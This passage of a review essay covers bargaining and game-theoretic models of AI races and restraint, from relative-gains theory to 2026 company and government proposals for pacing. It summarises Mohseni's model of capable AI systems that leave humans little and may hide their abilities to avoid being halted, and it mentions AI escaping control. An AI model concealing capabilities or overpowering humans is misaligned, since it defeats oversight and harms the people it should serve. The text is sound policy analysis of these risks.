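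The model still allows a deal. With linear utility and r at 0.5, B insists on at least a third of the gains, so it rejects a 90 to 10 split but accepts 60 to 40. Lieshout adds that Grieco overlooks what happens if there is no agreement. A state will join an ally that gains far more from the alliance if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. If the alternative to a deal on AI is a dangerous race, a party may accept a lopsided deal for the same reason.

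Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objects to treating r as a fixed preference. Powell argues that states that want only absolute gains may still worry about relative ones because of the constraints they face. A rival's larger gain matters if the rival can later use it to attack, turning B's relative loss into an absolute one. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), a political scientist's summary of the debate, attributes concern for relative gains to the security environment, including whether attack is easier than defence.

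On Powell's view, the size of the total matters again. Suppose B accepts 10% of a thousandfold expansion, but A may then conquer B and leave it with a tenth of what it has today. If B has logarithmic utility and refusing would keep it safe, it should still accept unless the chance of conquest exceeds 70%. For a tenfold expansion, the limit is 23%. Abundance can therefore outweigh a considerable risk of attack, but not if the attack is nearly certain or would kill everyone in B.

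The problem also shrinks with more parties, as the political scientist Duncan Snidal showed in 1991. Suppose again that A would gain 9 from a deal and B would gain 1. If they are the only two states, B falls 8 behind. If there are eight other states that gain nothing, B's nine rivals gain 1 each on average, the same as B. B still falls behind A but moves ahead of the other eight, a lead it would give up by refusing. Snidal accepts that relative gains can still hinder cooperation between two rivals. That may be the relevant case for advanced AI if the United States and China are so far ahead that each compares itself mainly with the other.

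### A lead that grows, and a promise that expires

Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same ratio of sizes. But AI might make the growth rate rise over time, and then a rival that follows the same path later falls further behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a toy economy whose size at time t is e to the power of t². If A is one period ahead of B, the ratio between them is e to the power of 2t + 1, which increases with time.

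| Time | A's economy | B's economy | Ratio | B's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 1 | 55 | 2.7 | 20 | 5% |
| 2 | 8,100 | 55 | 150 | 0.7% |

B becomes 55 times richer but almost irrelevant. In the relative-gains model, B would welcome this growth only if r were below 0.007 with linear utility, or below 0.5 with logarithmic utility. The example is deliberately extreme, since it assumes that A starts with a sizeable lead, that nothing slows growth, and that B can't copy A's technology. But it shows how a race could end in a decisive strategic advantage without any sabotage.

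The leader might not need to take anything from others either. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so most of the solar system's energy is still unclaimed. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country that reached these resources first could dominate the others without going to war or making anyone poorer. That would be a Pareto improvement as defined in the first section, but the other countries would have good reason to fear what the dominant country might do next.

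Their fear may lead them to act early. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why rational states ever fight, since war is destructive and some settlement would leave both sides better off. One answer is that states seeking better terms hide how strong and determined they are. Another is that at least one side would later have an incentive to break the settlement, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. He traces preventive war to this second problem, since a declining power may attack a rising one that cannot credibly promise to share later.

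For example, suppose the total will reach 1,000, a war would destroy a fifth of it, and the winner would take the rest. Today each side has an even chance of winning, so B expects 400 from fighting. Later, A would win 95% of the time, so B could expect only 40 from a war, and A would have no reason to offer it much more. Both sides would prefer 500 each to a war today, but B attacks now because A cannot bind itself to hand over 500 later.

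Risk aversion makes B more reluctant to fight, but it also lowers the offer B would have to accept later. If B has logarithmic utility and the loser of a fight is left with 0.05, fighting today is worth about as much to B as a guaranteed 6, while A could later avoid a fight by offering B about 0.08. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's argument to conclude that there is a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence.

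### When the stronger party is an AI

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies bargaining theory to humanity and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Mohseni argues that bargaining protects only what each party would have without a deal, which for humans could be worse than the world before AI. This is a reply to people who hope that humans and AI systems will always need each other and will both gain from exchange.

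The model has three main quantities. The first, x, is the share of resources humans need to be as well off as before AI. The AI's independence, θ, runs from 0 if it depends fully on humans to 1 if it doesn't need them. Finally, γ is the loss that humans could inflict if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce. An AI that does not care about humans will leave them better off than before only if

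x < 1 − θ + γ.

If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, x in Mohseni's formula is 0.1. Humans then need the AI to depend on them for more than a tenth of its output, or they need to be able to destroy that much, or some combination of the two. If productivity rises a thousandfold, x falls to 0.001. So growth makes humans much easier to satisfy, but if the AI needs nothing from them and they can't harm it, it still has no reason to give them anything.

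An AI that cares about humans would have a reason to leave them resources. But Mohseni finds that if its other goals are insatiable and its capability grows faster than the productivity of resources in human hands, it will leave humans enough only if it cares almost exclusively about their welfare. This limits the earlier hope that a little generosity from a rich enough actor would suffice. A little may be enough if the actor's main goals can be satisfied, or if what humans need becomes cheap as fast as the AI finds uses for resources.

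The model also applies if AI remains a tool. The stronger party is then whoever controls the AI, and the question is how much that party cares about everyone else. A group that has something the stronger party needs may still not get a good price for it. If several identical groups can supply it, they undercut each other until each gets only its fallback, so the groups with leverage are those that jointly control something irreplaceable.

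Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent and harder to hurt as it becomes more capable. An AI that could get everything it wanted elsewhere might leave humans alone, in which case humans would lose nothing if bargaining failed. Mohseni grants this but argues that humans could lose even without a war if the AI wanted the same land, energy and materials and could outbid them.

### Making restraint safe

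If Powell is right, the most direct way to address the relative-gains problem is to make attack unprofitable. Drexler suggests that good defences could protect even a much poorer party, and such defences would then reduce r itself. Whether AI will favour defence is uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse think drone swarms are currently cheaper to build than to stop. Against engineered pathogens, they recommend germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stocks of protective equipment and early detection, none of which threatens anyone.

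Some defences threaten other parties. A nuclear power with a reliable missile shield could strike first without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the shield was finished. Defence also protects whoever already holds a position. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that star systems would be easy to defend, which would make the first country to arrive very hard to dislodge. For defence to reassure everyone, the parties would have to agree beforehand on who owns what and deploy it at about the same pace.

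Verification addresses the other reason Fearon gives for war, that states conceal their strength, but it has to work even on parties with a motive to hide. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they found to be highly capable, such AIs may conceal their abilities whether or not they are aligned, so humans could not infer their intentions from the concealment. A treaty that penalized a country merely for having advanced AI would similarly encourage it to hide what it had. A treaty that limited particular uses, such as automated armies, would give a country less reason to hide its research.

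AI might also solve the commitment problem directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could build a treaty's limits into their automated militaries in a way each could verify, or have a third party's "treaty bots" enforce the treaty. In the example above, A could then promise B its 500, and B would have no reason to attack. Such an agreement could stay in force even after both sides regretted it, so they would need to decide in advance how to change it. Mohseni warns that the commitment device must bind a party that may later become smart enough to get around it, and that its terms will reflect the balance of power when the parties build it.

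A less ambitious method is to preserve some mutual dependence. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. If A cannot run its AI without components that only B makes, A has a reason to keep sharing with B whether or not its promises can be trusted, at least until A learns to make the components itself.

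## Racing or restraint when gains and dangers are shared

Verification and good defences would make restraint safer, but each party would still have to decide whether to hold back without being sure what its rival will do. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible, and pacing means developing it only as fast as safety work can keep up. Two rivals who would both gain from pacing may still race, depending on which strategic game they are playing.

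In a zero-sum contest, mutual restraint cannot make both sides better off. In a prisoner's dilemma, both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone, each side does best by matching the other's choice, so it holds back if it is confident enough that the other will.

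### How beliefs decide the game

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from payoffs that a supporter of racing might assign and revises them as it argues against racing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive domain. Each row of the table keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| What the parties believe | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Game |
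|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning brings dominance | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is also very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring dominance after all | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Borderline |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Stag hunt |

A zero-sum version would have 2, 4, 0 and 2, so the two sides' payoffs would always add up to 4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, but the last row shows how trust can affect A's choice. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 5p to A and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so A should hold back if p is above one third. In the first two rows, no value of p makes holding back the better choice for A.

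Shared dangers lower the value of a race because AI could cause a catastrophe in several largely independent ways. It might escape human control, a government could misuse an obedient AI, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war. Technical work on making AI do what its developers intend addresses only the first danger. Much of that work measures how dangerous a system is, which helps only if the developer is willing to stop.

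Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race brings dominance, because dominance may require a very large lead, and rivals can shrink a lead by stealing the trained model or sabotaging data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have proposed that states threaten to disable any project that gets close to superintelligence, which would make racing alone less attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about this proposal, since an attack on a data centre could escalate to nuclear war, and better algorithms may eventually make large, visible data centres unnecessary.

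In their tables, danger alone does not turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because they subtract it only when both sides race. This seems to make the payoff from racing alone too high. An AI that escapes control would harm its makers even if nobody else was racing, and if that risk cut the payoff from racing alone from 4 to below 3, the game would already be a stag hunt. But the final increase in the payoff from mutual cooperation, from 3 to 5, is generous because it assumes that cooperation works, and they concede that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing it.

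### Enmity and the price of losing

The danger of a race depends partly on how much each team minds losing to a rival. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) call this enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

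Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut raises the risk of disaster by ε. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams with μ = 1.

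| Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With five teams that know nothing, the risk at full enmity is 80%.

Less enmity always lowers the risk in this model, and shared gains could reduce enmity. If the winner credibly promised the loser an outcome worth half as much as winning, enmity (e) would fall to 0.5. With diminishing returns, abundance would mean the winner gives up less to keep that promise. However, the model has a single prize and each team chooses its level of safety only once, whereas real developers earn money along the way and can react to each other.

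### A race in which progress helps both

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns a profit of

exp(αA − βB), where α > β > 0.

A firm's progress raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Because α exceeds β, equal progress raises both firms' profits. For example, suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2 per year. A firm that races alone for a year raises its profit by 35% and cuts its rival's by 18%. If both race, both profits rise by about 10%.

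Safety work advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability stays within what safety work can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever, and the risk can rise as the gap grows. In the simplest case, the disaster rate is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, so the chance of a disaster within a year is 1 − exp(−λ).

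If the firms start level with each other and with safety, and discount future profits at rate r, the value of each strategy per unit of current profit is

- 1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace forever, and
- 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)) if both race forever.

Pacing is better for both when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), which is the growth they give up by slowing down. But a second cutoff, (1 − g)α, decides whether racing can persist anyway:

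- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Either firm would gain by leaving the pacing arrangement.
- Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and a race that continues from every position is not. A firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while, even against a rival that always races.

When risk rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing from the safety line would be as valuable as it is under the rising risk.

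In the middle region, firms may race even though both would do better by pacing. With g = 0.5, r = 0.25 and λ = 0.1 (a yearly risk of 9.5%), pacing is worth 5 years of current profits to each firm and racing is worth 4, yet each may race because it expects the other to. If the firms are level and one slows down alone, the other still pushes the frontier forward, so the risk stays the same and the firm that slowed loses ground. A leader can reduce the risk by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, such a pause is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing at once is worth 0.3448, about 1.5% more, which is enough to keep the leader racing.

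A threat to race forever after any breach can sustain permanent pacing, but only if both firms prefer pacing to racing and start soon enough. In the example with λ = 0.1, two equally advanced firms would pause to let safety catch up only if this took less than about 1.8 years. Otherwise, both would rather keep racing.

### What faster growth does to the incentive to pace

The next table shows how the cutoffs move, expressed as yearly chances of disaster.

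| Assumptions | Pacing possible above | Racing no longer stable above |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 | 4.9% | 13.9% |
| Own progress pays more (α = 0.4) | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| A rival's progress hurts less (β = 0.1) | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| Safety work is faster (g = 0.9) | 1.0% | 3.0% |

In the second and third rows, profits in a joint race grow twice as fast, and the risk needed to make pacing worthwhile roughly doubles because waiting forgoes more profit. The third row also qualifies the lesson about enmity. Making a rival's success less harmful weakens the incentive to race for a fixed prize, but here it also makes racing together more profitable.

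This complicates Drexler's argument that abundance favours restraint, which assumes the expansion will come unless a fight destroys it, whereas here restraint delays it. Multiplying both firms' profits by a thousand would move neither cutoff, because pacing and racing would both become a thousand times more valuable. Diminishing returns would favour restraint, though. If a party valued profits at their square root, both cutoffs would halve. So governments or founders who already feel rich might pace at risks that a profit-maximising firm would accept.

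Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs, but if risk rises steadily with distance, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk even when safety work is very fast. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If firms counted some of the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

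Secrecy makes pacing harder. If each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys its new model, a firm can race secretly and build a lead before anyone can respond. In the running example, pacing survives a delay of up to about 3.1 years at λ = 0.1, but only about six months at λ = 0.06, which is slightly above the lower cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour outside evaluators who report on models before release. Armstrong and colleagues find that information usually raises the risk, because a team that knows its rival is close behind takes fewer safety precautions. Observation is useful in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can respond to a breach later. Their model also assumes that an undeployed system is harmless, so it may understate the danger of secret work.

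### The argument over the race story

Those who want the United States to race usually describe something like the first row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, putting "the free world's very survival" at stake. *Winning the Race*, the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In September 2026, President Trump said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and played down calls for a slowdown.

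Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make AI safe and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this assumes China would not start a preventive war first, and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports both sides. A leader has room to slow down, but when the risk is moderate it may refuse unless it expects its rival to slow down too after catching up.

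Rendall and colleagues also argue that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, at least in public, and that the story of a race could provoke it to start. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls this story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under some conditions. This evidence is suggestive, but a secret programme would leave few public traces.

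*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, gives a similar warning. It holds that the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling. One contributor, the war historian Lawrence Freedman, describes how domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as real strategic need does. Another, Verity Harding, thinks competition over AI is inevitable but that calling it an arms race encourages nationalism and leaves less room for collaboration.

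The claim that the race story is self-fulfilling makes most sense if the game is a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides race whatever anyone says, but in the stag hunt above, a speech that lowers China's confidence in American restraint from 50% to 20% would change China's best choice from restraint to racing. Much of the disagreement about rhetoric is therefore a disagreement about payoffs. Someone who believes the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world has little reason to think softer language would help.

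Testing the claim would require varying the framing while keeping the payoffs fixed, for instance in a survey experiment or a simulated crisis. Rendall and colleagues rely instead on history, public statements and policy. Turobov, Coyle and Harding, in *Moving beyond competition*, analysed 714 policy documents published between 2016 and March 2024 by the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, and found mostly complementary approaches. They recommend starting with fields such as health and farming, where cooperation raises fewer security concerns. But much of these organisations' work is cooperation between governments, so their documents are weak evidence of how Washington or Beijing would respond to a different framing.

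### What companies and governments did in late 2026

Some company leaders have moved towards restraint. In January 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that democracies must outpace autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In September, he called for pacing frontier AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms from competition.

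On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety grew. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

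Such limits need a measure that rivals can check. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes a suggestion to base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards other ways of improving their models. If so, a company could stay under the limit and still pull ahead through hidden capability.

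Governments have sent mixed signals. In a November 30 statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. China's former vice foreign minister Fu Ying argued in 2025 that people can keep AI under control as long as the two powers work together. Her argument is encouraging, but it doesn't commit Beijing to a limit.

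A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as slowing a rival while refusing to slow oneself. The rule fits the first part of that definition, but it could still support pacing if the United States used the time it gained for safety work. Beijing, however, would find it hard to tell whether the United States intended to race or to pace.

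Most of these appeals rest on shared danger. Amodei warns that capability is outrunning safety, while Altman, Brockman, Burnham and Fu all stress control. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) puts more emphasis on shared gains, presenting AI as a broad source of economic growth. The Manchester Compact puts less emphasis on them, though it refers to beneficial use. The emphasis on danger fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the risk of disaster is the only reason to slow down and the prospect of growth is a reason to hurry. An appeal to shared gains would encourage restraint only if it changed what the loser gets, for example by guaranteeing a share to whoever comes second.
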